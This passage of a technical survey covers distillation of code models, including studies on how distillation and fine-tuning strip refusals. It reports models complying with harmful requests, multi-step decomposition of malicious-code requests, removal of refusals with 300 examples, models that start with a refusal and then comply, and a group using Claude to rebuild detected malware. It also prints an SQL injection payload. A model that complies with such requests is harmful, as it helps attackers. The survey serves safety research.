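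Smaller experiments tested parts of the method separately. With GPT-4o writing the problems, taking difficulty into account when choosing concepts raised a student's LiveCodeBench score from 34.9% to 37.5%. Training the 14-billion-parameter model to write hard problems raised the score from 36.1% to 37.9%. This second comparison resembles the one AKD lacks, since each set had 20,000 problems and only the model that wrote them differed.

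QueST's difficulty measure also has weaknesses. Programs can give different outputs because a problem is badly worded, and they can all give the same wrong output. Hu and colleagues discard problems for which most outputs are failed executions, but programs written for a vague problem can still run. The measure also reflects difficulty for GPT-4o, which may differ from difficulty for the student. And because each problem needs eight solutions and about twenty tests, the calculation is too slow to guide the problem generator continuously through reinforcement learning.

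### Problems based on a model's own failures

In *SwS*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured weakness more directly by recording which problems a model failed to learn. They studied only mathematics and trained the model with reinforcement learning rather than having it copy a teacher's answers. Their work is still a useful contrast to AKD because every stage checks something that AKD assumes.

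In one study, researchers first trained a model on an existing problem set and tracked its accuracy on each problem. They counted a problem as a weakness if accuracy never reached 50% in any pass through the data and also tended to fall over time. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct then wrote new problems by recombining concepts from the failed ones, with more new problems for subject areas that had more failures. Two large models rated the quality of the new problems.

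Each new problem then had to pass two more checks. First, a reasoning model solved it several times, and at least half of the answers had to agree. Then the model in training attempted it, and its accuracy had to fall within a set range, such as 25% to 75%. This removes problems that the model always solves, which a small margin in AKD may fail to distinguish from hard ones. It also removes problems that the model never solves, because it cannot learn from them in this form of reinforcement learning.

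A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the extra problems averaged 56.7% on eight benchmarks, compared with 46.7% after the same number of training steps on the original problems. The gain for a 3-billion-parameter model was only 2.5 points. The 7-billion-parameter model's gain is somewhat inflated by scoring the two AIME contests, which have only 30 problems each, on a single attempt. Using the average over 32 attempts for those contests reduces the gain from 10.0 to about 8.3 points.

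### Ask to Distill trains the question writer on disagreement

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask to Distill*, looked for questions on which a teacher's feedback would most help a particular student. They used on-policy distillation, so training needed no solutions to the questions.

A copy of the student writes the questions and learns through reinforcement learning to write better ones. To score a question, the original student answers it, and a program compares the two models' probabilities at every token $t$ of the answer. The score for each token is

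$$s_t = \min\!\left(\frac{d_t}{d_{\text{ref}}},\, 1\right) w_t$$

Here $d_t$ is the KL divergence between teacher and student, computed over the tokens that either model ranks as most likely, and $d_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed scale. $w_t$ is the total probability that the teacher gives to the student's leading candidates. The score includes $w_t$ because training adjusts only those candidates, so the student learns little when the teacher's most likely token is not among them. If $d_t$ is half of $d_{\text{ref}}$ and $w_t$ is 0.9, the score is 0.45. If $d_t$ is larger than $d_{\text{ref}}$ but $w_t$ is only 0.1, the score is 0.1.

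The reward for the question adds up these scores over an answer of length $L$:

$$R(q) = \frac{P_{\text{len}}\, P_{\text{div}}}{L^{\alpha}} \sum_{t=1}^{L} s_t$$

$P_{\text{len}}$ penalizes questions that lead to long answers, $P_{\text{div}}$ penalizes questions that resemble others in the batch, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, limits the advantage of length.

Sun and colleagues tested three teacher–student pairs on six programming benchmarks. The table gives average scores in per cent. "Existing questions" come from Nvidia's OpenCodeReasoning collection, and "untrained writer" means the student wrote the questions without reinforcement learning.

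| Student and teacher | Student before | Teacher | Existing questions | Untrained writer | Ask to Distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 28.7 | 41.8 | 34.5 | 33.5 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 28.7 | 50.0 | 30.2 | 29.5 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 19.7 | 32.0 | 20.2 | 19.8 | 21.2 |

The comparison with the untrained writer isolates the effect of targeting, because only the questions differ. Targeting added about six points for each of the first two pairs and 1.4 for the third. The scores are averages of three runs, which makes them more reliable than AKD's single figures.

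The student improved mainly on difficult problems. With the first teacher, its score on interview-level APPS problems rose from 19.1% to 36.0%, while its score on the short tasks of MBPP+ fell from 68.8% to 68.5%. The stronger teacher produced a weaker student, as sometimes happens when small students learn from long reasoning traces.

Sun and colleagues also tested the method's scoring signal directly, though only in mathematics. For each of 1,500 questions, they made a single training update and measured how much closer the student came to the teacher on a separate set of questions. The average disagreement on a question correlated with this improvement at 0.73. After they accounted for answer length, the student's success rate and its uncertainty, the correlation fell to 0.39. Disagreement therefore adds information beyond those simpler measures, but it leaves much of the variation in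 improvement unexplained.

Questions that look difficult are not always the most useful. In one example, a short question about arranging letters gave a higher average score per token than a geometry problem that looked harder, and the student's answer to it was 38% shorter. This is a reason to doubt the assumption behind AKD's incremental prompt that more complex exercises teach the student more.

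Repeating the loop brought little benefit. With the 30-billion-parameter teacher, the first round raised the average on three benchmarks from 29.0% to 40.5%, and two more rounds raised it only to 41.0%. Lion also improved most in its first round, and AKD got worse with repetition. Developers can probably get most of the benefit from one round of targeting.

The reward is computed without known correct answers, so a question can score well whether the teacher is usefully correcting the student or is confidently wrong while the student is right. Filters remove questions with missing context or broken formatting, but they do not check whether the teacher's answers are correct.

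### Testing whether harder problems improve robustness

QueST and Ask to Distill provide good evidence that targeted problems can improve a student's programming ability. Both test students on benchmark problems in their original wording, so neither shows whether students also perform better on reworded tasks or code with renamed variables.

Training on adversarial exercises could make a student more or less robust. Varied and difficult exercises might teach it to read a task closely instead of matching it to a familiar one. But AKD's opposite and deceptive exercises teach the student that a small change in a task can call for a different program, while robustness often requires recognising that a change makes no difference. A student that has seen many trick questions might look for a trick in a harmless rewording. Roh and colleagues also found that the DeepSeek-R1 students they tested lost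 accuracy when the same contest problems appeared in new settings, so skill at contest problems does not guarantee robustness.

A developer could also use the adversarial loop to improve robustness directly. They would reword each problem, keep only the versions on which the student fails, and train the student on those versions paired with the tested program for the original. Adversarially Robust Distillation similarly trains image classifiers on the changes that mislead them most.

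To find out whether such targeting works, the developer would compare the resulting student with one trained on the same number of randomly chosen rewordings. The developer should then test both students on kinds of rewording that were absent from both training sets. Otherwise a student could score well by learning how one model tends to paraphrase.

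## Refusal of harmful requests after distillation, 2025 and 2026

Developers train student code models on exercises that rarely include harmful requests, so even thousands of these exercises can contain no examples of refusal.

Since early 2025, several groups of researchers have tested distilled models with harmful requests. Most found that the distilled models complied more often than the models they were built from, though the size of the increase varied widely with the training data and even with how the data was formatted. Few of these studies trained the distilled models on code or asked them to write it.

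### Why a student may stop refusing

Refusals are rare in distillation data, and a common filter removes the few that occur. The filter keeps only answers that pass a set of tests, and a refusal contains no program to test.

Many students start from models that already refuse harmful requests, but further training can remove this behavior even when all the new data are harmless. The fine-tuning loss does not penalize changes in how the student responds to requests outside the training data. A refusal usually depends on the first few words of the reply, such as "I can't help with that". Training on thousands of replies that begin the task immediately makes such openings less likely, and because the model uses the same parameters for every request, the change can spread to harmful ones.

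Companies that sell access to a model also have safeguards outside it. Classifiers can block requests before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user, and staff can monitor and close accounts. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage group that used Anthropic's model Claude to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. Claude's refusals had not prevented this work, but Anthropic's investigators found and disrupted it. A student model trained on Claude's answers might learn some of its refusals, but the training could not transfer safeguards that operate outside Claude, such as classifiers and human investigations.

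### Safety tests of the DeepSeek-R1 students

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter student with Llama 3.3 70B, the model DeepSeek built it from, on four sets of harmful requests. AIR-Bench has 5,694 prompts based on government rules and company policies. The other three sets come from CyberSecEval, a collection of security tests: 377 requests for help with cyberattacks, 500 attempts to misuse a tool that runs code, and 200 conversations in which the model is told to deceive another model with targeted phishing messages. The table gives the percentage of responses that GPT-4o judged safe.

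| Test | Llama 3.3 70B (before) | 70B student | DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | OpenAI o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 | 70.1 |
| Cyberattacks | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 | 80.9 |
| Misuse of a code tool | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 | 95.4 |
| Phishing | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 |

The student was less safe than Llama 3.3 on all four tests, with by far the largest drop, 27 points, on misuse of a code tool. The drop on cyberattacks is small enough to be due to chance. The drop on phishing could not have been large, because Llama 3.3 behaved safely in only eight of the 200 conversations. The student was safer than its teacher, R1, on cyberattacks but less safe on AIR-Bench and the code tool, so it did not simply inherit R1's level of safety. The high scores of o3-mini may partly reflect filters that OpenAI runs outside the model.

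In the R1 models, the written reasoning usually determines whether they refuse a request. They refuse if they consider there whether the request is safe and decide that it isn't, but answer if they go straight to solving the problem. This suggests one way learning from reasoning traces could weaken refusal, since traces of mathematics and programming problems give a student model no practice at considering safety.

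The student also gave more capable help when it complied. In the phishing test, it averaged 1.96 for social engineering on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 1.61 for Llama 3.3. But it was not more willing to answer every kind of question. Of 250 harmless questions that only sound dangerous, it wholly or partly refused 5.2%, compared with 3.2% for Llama 3.3, a difference of five questions.

A Chinese-language study appears at first to disagree. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested all six R1 students for the telecommunications company China Unicom. One task used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model could identify risky content. The other asked questions a model should decline, and measured how often it declined and how often it responded harmfully. The table shows each percentage before and after distillation.

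| Student | Risk identification | Declined | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.5 → 54.4 | 59.0 → 59.0 | 15.8 → 7.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0 → 66.5 | 64.2 → 60.5 | 7.1 → 3.0 |
| Llama 8B | 69.2 → 76.5 | 60.7 → 59.4 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 91.6 → 81.9 | 63.9 → 59.4 | 0.0 → 1.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 87.7 → 82.1 | 63.7 → 62.9 | 0.0 → 0.9 |
| Llama 70B | 87.4 → 82.6 | 52.5 → 55.1 | 6.9 → 3.5 |

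Risk identification got worse in four of the six students, yet harmful responses became less common in four. Both can happen because a model can respond to a risky question without refusing or saying anything harmful. The 7-billion-parameter student refused less often than the earlier model and also gave harmful responses less often. If no response counts as both a refusal and harmful, the share of responses that were neither rose from 28.7% to 36.5%. The two students whose harmful responses increased had started at zero, so their rates could not have fallen.

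The 70-billion-parameter student, which appears in both studies, was less safe than Llama 3.3 in English, but in Chinese it declined slightly more questions and gave half as many harmful responses. Zhang, Lei and colleagues suggest that Chinese text in R1's training examples helped the 8-billion-parameter Llama student, whose original model had seen little Chinese. The same effect may explain part of the larger student's better results in Chinese. Results also varied by topic. In Chinese, the 70-billion-parameter student declined fewer questions about discrimination (19.8%, down from 25.9%) but more about other violations of social values (81.2%, up from 72.2%). In English, Zhou, Liu and colleagues found it more than 20 points less safe than Llama 3.3 on security risks but 11 points safer on hate and toxicity. For a developer of code models, the security results therefore matter more than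 an overall score.

The Chinese study also can't show that distillation removed refusals from five of the six students. It compares every student with an instruction-tuned model, meaning one trained to follow requests and usually to refuse harmful ones, but DeepSeek built only the 70-billion-parameter student from such a model. It built the other five from base models without this training, so their figures compare distillation with instruction tuning. Those base models may have refused few harmful requests to begin with.

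Weak refusals were fairly easy to strengthen. Zhang, Lei and colleagues fine-tuned R1 and the smaller models distilled from it on about 50,000 examples that mixed safety instructions with reasoning. This raised the rate at which the models declined risky questions by 18.39%. The researchers saw no significant decline in reasoning on their tests, which included programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

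### Distillation on harmless instructions

DeepSeek's students differ from the original models in too many ways to show what caused the change. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They started with three small instruction-tuned models that already refused most harmful requests, then distilled a larger model from the same family into each. They trained on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 harmless general instructions, with a loss that gave equal weight to the correct answers and the teacher's soft labels.

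A chat template is a set of special markers that mark where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. One version of each student was trained on instructions with these markers, and another on the instructions as plain text. All the students were then tested with the markers, which a deployed assistant would also use. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each student answered from two collections, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench. Safety studies call this an attack success rate, but unlike the rate used in the classifier experiments, it includes requests that the model already answered before training.

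| Student | Test | Before distillation | After, plain text | After, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |

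After training with the chat template, all three students answered more harmful requests on both tests, although nothing in the training data was harmful. Training on plain text had a much smaller effect, and almost none in Qwen. This is probably because training with the template's markers changes what the student writes immediately after them, where a refusal would have to start.

The students also learned less from plain text than with the chat template. The Llama student's score on ordinary instructions, measured by overlap with reference answers, rose from 19.8 to 24.8 with plain text and to 29.0 with the chat template. Budathoki and colleagues argue that weaker learning does not explain the better safety, because another Llama model learned more than the plain-text student but answered fewer HarmBench requests. However, that model was trained without soft labels, so the comparison changes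 two things at once.

Fine-tuning on the same data with the chat template, but without a teacher, produced models that answered 28.7%, 53.2% and 41.7% of the SORRY-Bench requests (in the order of the table), almost the same as distillation. On HarmBench, the teacher's soft labels made the Llama student clearly worse (39.8%, compared with 22.5%) and the Gemma student somewhat worse, but made no real difference to Qwen. Much of the loss of refusals therefore comes from further training of any kind. The results can be explained without subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to them.

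Budathoki and colleagues also gave the teacher and student different prompt formats, and concluded that the student's format is the main cause of the damage. Their figures support this only weakly. When only the Llama student saw the chat template, it answered 13.4% of the HarmBench requests, barely more than the original 12.2%. When teacher and student both saw plain text, it answered 29.8%. Gemma's SORRY-Bench figure rose to 51.4% when both models used the chat template, but stayed below 20% in every other combination. The large losses occurred when the formats matched, perhaps because a student learns less overall when its teacher reads a differently formatted prompt.

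Neither the training data nor the tests were about programming, so the experiment doesn't show how much less often a student model trained on code would refuse harmful requests. But it does show that a developer who finds only harmless examples in a dataset can't assume the student will keep refusing.

### Safety answers that made students less safe

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried adding refusals to the training data as a remedy. They gave about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to a teacher model, OpenAI's o1-mini, and fine-tuned three students on its replies. They then tested the students on MultiJail, a separate set of 3,150 harmful prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge.

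The teacher gave unsafe responses to 3.1% of the test prompts. After distillation, all three students' rates rose further above it, from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma-2-2B, from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B, and from 12.5% to 13.9% for Llama-3-8B. Repeated training runs confirmed the first two increases. Llama's increase was not statistically significant, but it gave fewer safe responses because more of its replies made no sense as answers. Larger models from the same families also got worse, by 0.85 to 8.43 percentage points.

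The most useful explanation from Zhang, Liu and colleagues is that many of o1-mini's replies engaged with the request instead of simply refusing it. Some discussed a sensitive topic carefully, worked through a multiple-choice question about safe behaviour, or played along with part of an unsafe scenario while avoiding the dangerous content. Another model classified 33.1% of the replies as borderline cases of this sort and 57.2% as simple refusals. A large model may be able to stop such an answer before it becomes harmful, but a small one may learn mainly to engage with the request.

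An experiment supports this account. When the researchers removed the borderline replies and trained the students again, the damage shrank, and two of the models ended up safer than before distillation. They also suggest that distillation magnified the teacher's rare failures, but this explanation has less support because they did not isolate the effect of those failures.

The students also got worse at mathematics, losing five to eight points of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The losses persisted after the borderline replies were removed. The training data contained no mathematics, so the students apparently lost skills that the training did not cover. A student trained only on programs could stop refusing harmful requests for the same reason. Some training prompts were about malware, but the study did not test the students on writing it.

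### Different routes to a reasoning model

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* compares three ways of turning an instruction-tuned model into one that reasons: fine-tuning on written reasoning, reinforcement learning, and distillation from a stronger reasoning model. On a set of adversarial prompts called HADES, the safety score fell from 80% for the instruction-tuned models to 20% for the distilled ones.

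On harmless prompts, the distilled models' toxic output was close to that of the instruction-tuned models, while reinforcement learning raised it from 17.7% to 31.4% and fine-tuning on written reasoning raised it to 41.9%. On harmless questions about whether an action was morally wrong, the fine-tuned models' refusals rose from 0.5% to 82.7% and their accuracy fell from 59.1% to 25.7%, so counting refusals alone would overstate how safe these models are.

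These comparisons can't establish which route is safest. The results for each route are averages over different models, and two of the routes can overlap, because fine-tuning on reasoning written by a larger model is also off-policy distillation. None of the six properties in the study concerns code.

The study also used KL divergence to measure how far each model's token probabilities had shifted from those of the instruction-tuned model. Larger shifts often went with larger losses of trustworthiness. A large shift is a useful warning sign when the starting model was already safe, but making an unsafe model safer also requires shifting its probabilities.

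### Teaching a student to reason about safety rules

In deliberative alignment, a reasoning model receives a request together with the written policy that covers it, then produces a reasoning trace and a reply. A second model filters out unsafe replies. The developer then removes the policy from the prompts and trains a student on the remaining requests, traces and replies, so that the student learns to recall and apply the relevant rule without seeing it.

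Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, paired seven teachers, including models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, with six students of up to 14 billion parameters, and trained on 41,000 examples. The larger teachers gave fewer harmful replies to the training prompts, but they did not reliably produce safer students. This resembles the finding that small students don't always learn reasoning best from the strongest teacher. Using a weak teacher damaged the student's general ability. The 14-billion-parameter student's score on general knowledge and mathematics fell by about half after it learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

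The students were also inconsistent. When the researchers drew eight replies to the same harmful request, many of the requests that had produced an unsafe reply at first got a safe one more than half of the time. To find out where the unsafe replies came from, they compared the trained student with the same model before training. For a reply of $L$ tokens, they computed

$$\bar{D} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \mathrm{KL}\big(p^s(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\|\, p^0(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)$$

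where $p^s$ and $p^0$ are the next-token probabilities of the trained and original models, and $y_{<t}$ is the prompt and the reply so far. Unsafe replies had a lower average divergence. On those replies, the trained student was still behaving much like the original model, which suggests that the new training had covered the old behaviour only in part.

They turned this into a defence. The student writes eight replies, and a program picks the one on which its internal state differs most from that of the original model. Averaged over all the pairs, this method cut the rate of successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three sets of adversarial prompts. The student's scores fell by 7.6% on mathematics and 11.4% on general knowledge, although the researchers describe the loss in ordinary performance as minimal. The student also has to generate at least eight times as much text for each answer. They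 did not test the method on code.

All of these students learned safety from text that a teacher had written. On-policy distillation would also cover the student's own unsafe replies.

### Requests for malicious code

Most studies that test refusal with programming tasks do not cover distillation. *MoCHA* (Zhou, Wahed and colleagues, 2025) introduces a collection of more than 10,000 requests for malicious code in 13 categories, such as ransomware, keyloggers and backdoors. Some requests are direct or disguised, and others are spread over several messages that each look innocent. For example, an attacker who wants a program that deletes a user's files might first ask for code to list the folders in the user's home directory, then for code to delete folders and their contents.

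None of the tested models refused reliably. Commercial models refused between 13.0% and 54.5% of the requests, and open models between 2.5% and 49.0%. The commercial models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, so these figures do not describe current ones. Still, a teacher may provide few examples of refusing requests for malicious code. A student trained on single questions and answers is also not trained to detect when harmless-looking steps add up to something dangerous.

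Fine-tuning open models on the collection's training examples raised their refusal rates by up to 36% and also improved refusal on other sets of malicious requests. The models' HumanEval+ and MBPP+ scores changed little, but those benchmarks contain ordinary programming tasks, so they do not test whether the models had started to refuse legitimate security work.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how a code model stops refusing harmful requests. The paper is about harmful fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a provider's model on examples of compliance with such requests. After training on only 300 of these examples, three models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, complied with at least 97% of the cybersecurity requests in HarmBench.

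Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder on 300 harmful instructions from general domains weakened its refusal of malicious code requests more than fine-tuning on either of two cybersecurity datasets did. After the general fine-tuning, the model complied with 92% to 98% of the requests in three tests. Refusal in a code model therefore seems to depend on behaviour that it uses for all kinds of requests. This makes the results from general distillation more relevant to code models, although harmless data weaken refusal much less than examples of compliance do.

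After fine-tuning, the models' internal activity still differed between harmful and harmless requests, but the difference no longer led to a refusal. Tian and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to separate the two kinds of request. Its score stayed above 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Budathoki and colleagues, however, found that distillation with the chat template made harmful and harmless prompts harder to separate inside the student. Both findings could be correct if training changes how a model represents harm, because Tian and colleagues fitted a new classifier to each fine-tuned model.

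Some models also opened with a refusal and then complied. After fine-tuning on cybersecurity examples, Qwen2.5-Coder had a more than 90% probability of opening with a refusal on 32 of 110 harmful requests, but it went on to produce harmful content in 22 of those cases. A test that checks only for phrases such as "I'm sorry" would count these replies as safe.

Their defence, SafeHold, addresses both parts of the problem. The provider prepares eight harmful requests with trusted refusals and keeps a frozen copy of the original model. At every training step, one term in the loss keeps the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply close to those of the frozen copy. Another trains the model to write each refusal in full. Compared with undefended fine-tuning, SafeHold lowered compliance with harmful requests by an average of 72 percentage points and raised HumanEval scores by 10. The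 defended models refused 2.7% of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

A company distilling its own model controls the training, so it could add the same two terms. They might work well, since harmless data weaken refusals less than the data SafeHold was built to resist, but Tian and colleagues did not test distillation.

### The 2026 dispute over copied models

Loss of refusal became a political issue in February 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said it had traced the campaigns to these companies through network addresses, request metadata and other technical evidence, and that the campaigns had concentrated on Claude's strongest abilities, including coding, tool use and agentic reasoning.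 Anthropic said models built this way are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that American companies use against cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Similar accusations followed. A White House memo, reported in ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*, alleged a deliberate, industrial-scale campaign by China to distil American models. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba, as Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* describes a joint warning from three US security agencies and China's reply of 9 September, in which the Ministry of Commerce said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique.

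On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described attempts since early July to make its models reproduce reasoning that the company hides from users. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to Moonshot, but *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) went further than the February statement, saying that distilled models had "in practice, been released without proportionally robust safeguards" and accusing another Chinese company, Zhipu, of distilling the cybersecurity abilities of leading American models.

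Anthropic's claim is correct for safeguards outside the model. A rival that trains on Claude's answers doesn't get Anthropic's classifiers or account monitoring, however many answers it collects. If the rival publishes its model's parameters, it also can't monitor what people do with them.

For refusals held in the parameters, the claim is plausible but harder to establish. The February statement describes campaigns aimed at coding and agents, and such data would contain few refusals. The closest public parallel is the experiment with o1-mini, which used a commercial teacher with strong refusals. Every student was less safe than o1-mini after learning from it, but this was also true before. A safety gap between Claude and a suspected copy would therefore not show that copying had caused the gap.

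The accused companies' models had weak refusals in some tests. Zhang, Lei and colleagues cite an experiment by Cisco's Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania in which DeepSeek-R1 failed to refuse any of 50 harmful prompts. In tests by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, R1 responded safely to only 7.4% of requests for help with cyberattacks, and DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same company, to only 14.6%. DeepSeek released R1 more than a year before Anthropic's accusation, and these tests don't show whether Claude's answers helped to train it. A company that does little safety training will produce models with weak refusals whether or not it trains them on another company's model.

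Separating these causes would require comparing two versions of the same model that differ only in whether they were trained on the copied answers. Only the accused companies could make that comparison. The smaller the part copied answers played in training, the less likely they are to explain how a model responds to harmful requests. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats the benefit of distillation to Chinese companies as an open question.

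Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. It competes with these companies, and in its February statement it cited the campaigns to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. That interest does not make its description of the fraudulent accounts wrong, but it published no safety tests of the resulting models with the statement.

A company that distils another's model can still decide what its own model refuses. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write alternatives to politically sensitive questions that censors would accept, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects. China Unicom strengthened the refusals of R1 and the models distilled from it with about 50,000 examples. But if a company publishes its model's parameters, users can remove the refusals, and Tian and colleagues did so in their experiments with only 300 examples.

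## Security of the code that students write, 2025 and 2026

A model that refuses to write malware can still leave a security hole in a legitimate program. For example, a page that looks up customers can work as the user requested and still be vulnerable, because neither the request nor the tests cover what an attacker might type into it.

### A database query that an attacker can rewrite

The Python code below looks up a user by joining the visitor's text to a database command:

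```python
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

A visitor who types `Alice` gets Alice's record. A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` turns the end of the command into `WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'`. The last part is always true, so the database returns every user's record. The safe form sends the command and the visitor's text separately, and the database then treats the text only as a name to look for:

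```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

Both versions find Alice, so both pass a test that looks up only ordinary names. This flaw, SQL injection, is number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses. Researchers often use CWE categories to choose test problems.

### Static analysers, exploit tests and joint scores

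A static analyser such as CodeQL reads a program without running it and reports dangerous patterns, like a query that includes unchecked input. This takes little effort, but an analyser can flag safe code and miss real flaws. An exploit test runs the program and attacks it, for example by entering the text above and checking whether other users' records come back. Exploit tests give stronger evidence, but someone has to write an attack for each task.

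A program that does nothing passes every exploit test. Researchers therefore also report a joint score, the share of programs that both work and resist attack:

$$\text{joint score} = \text{share that work} \times \text{share of working programs that are secure}$$

*DeepGuard* (2026) shows why the joint score, the share of programs that both work and are secure, matters. SafeCoder, an earlier method that trains models on real security fixes, raised the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's working programs that were secure from 76.5% to 82.3%. But the share of programs that worked fell from 91.0% to 63.9%, so the joint score fell from 69.6% to 52.7%.

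Better results from static analysers may also not carry over to exploit tests. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) fine-tuned two Gemma models in three ways to write better code and compared them with the original models. The original models generated four answers per task, and a ranking based partly on analysers selected one. When both used the same number of model calls, the analysers found fewer problems in the fine-tuned models' code, but that code did not do clearly better on two sets of exploit tests.

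### How often large models write insecure code

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. In each task, the code around a vulnerability has been removed, and an agent must rewrite it from a description that never mentions security. Hidden tests check whether the new code works and whether the original attack still succeeds. Six frontier agents wrote working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but their code was both working and secure in only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score on this joint measure.

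In one task, the agent had to write a program that imports an archive of settings. Kimi-K3 wrote 33 checks of its own, and its program passed all 14 hidden functional tests. The program failed all four security tests because it loaded the files with a function that lets an uploaded file create arbitrary objects. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used a restricted version of the same function and passed.

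The agents did best on weaknesses that careful programmers avoid by habit. About 34% of their attempts at memory-safety tasks produced code that was working and secure, compared with fewer than 1% on tasks where the program had to withhold sensitive information. The descriptions of those tasks do not specify who should see what, so the agent has to work it out.

Wu and colleagues chose difficult cases where programmers had already made a security mistake, so these rates don't describe ordinary code. Kadam found higher joint scores on two other collections of exploit tests. On CWEval, which has 119 short tasks, three leading closed models scored 73% to 75% and three weaker open models scored 45% to 49%. On BaxBench, where the model writes the server side of a web application, the closed models scored 56% to 59% and the open models 26% to 33%. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested seven mostly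 older models on 500 prompts each and found vulnerabilities in 48.4% of the outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of them, and 62.4% of those from GPT-4o.

A student that faithfully copied a teacher that writes insecure code would learn to write the same flaws. The usual filter keeps answers that pass functional tests, so it would not remove these flaws. On the tasks built by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Sol's code worked in 89.1% of cases but was both working and secure in only 24.7%, so about 72% of the answers that passed this filter would still be vulnerable. Adversarial Knowledge Distillation does not use this filter.

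A developer could improve the data by changing the teacher's prompt. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6-Sol's joint score rose to 46.2%, and the vulnerable share of its working answers fell to about 47%. Two other models improved by 16 to 17 points, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one point. Using several teachers could also help, if exploit tests picked out the secure answers. For 198 of the 450 tasks, at least one of the six agents solved the task securely without the added sentence, compared with 113 for the best agent alone.

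### SecPI removes the security prompt before training

Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *SecPI*, used a detailed security prompt to produce the teacher's answers and then trained students without it:

1. A language model reads a sample of general programming problems and keeps those whose solutions could plausibly contain a catalogued weakness. This left 1,327 problems, all in Python.
2. DeepSeek-R1 solves each problem under a prompt that tells it to list the weaknesses that might apply, draft a program, and revise the program to prevent them.
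3. The student trains on the problem, R1's reasoning and R1's program, with the security prompt removed.

For a problem $x$, a security prompt $c$ and an answer $y$ that includes the reasoning, this amounts to

$$y \sim p^t(\cdot \mid c, x), \qquad L(\theta) = -\log p^s_\theta(y \mid x)$$

As with the safety policy in deliberative alignment, the teacher is given $c$ but the student isn't, so the student learns to account for security without a reminder.

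SecPI filters the problems but not R1's answers, so some of the programs in the training data may be broken or insecure. Wang and colleagues suggest rejecting poor answers as a future improvement.

They trained four models that already reasoned before answering. QwQ 32B had learned this through reinforcement learning, and the other three were DeepSeek's R1 students. The table shows percentages before and after SecPI. The first three result columns are for CWEval, and the share of working programs is calculated from the other two.

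| Student | Working | Secure, among working programs | Working and secure | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 84 → 71 | 57.5 → 87.5 | 48.2 → 62.2 | 59.4 → 52.6 |
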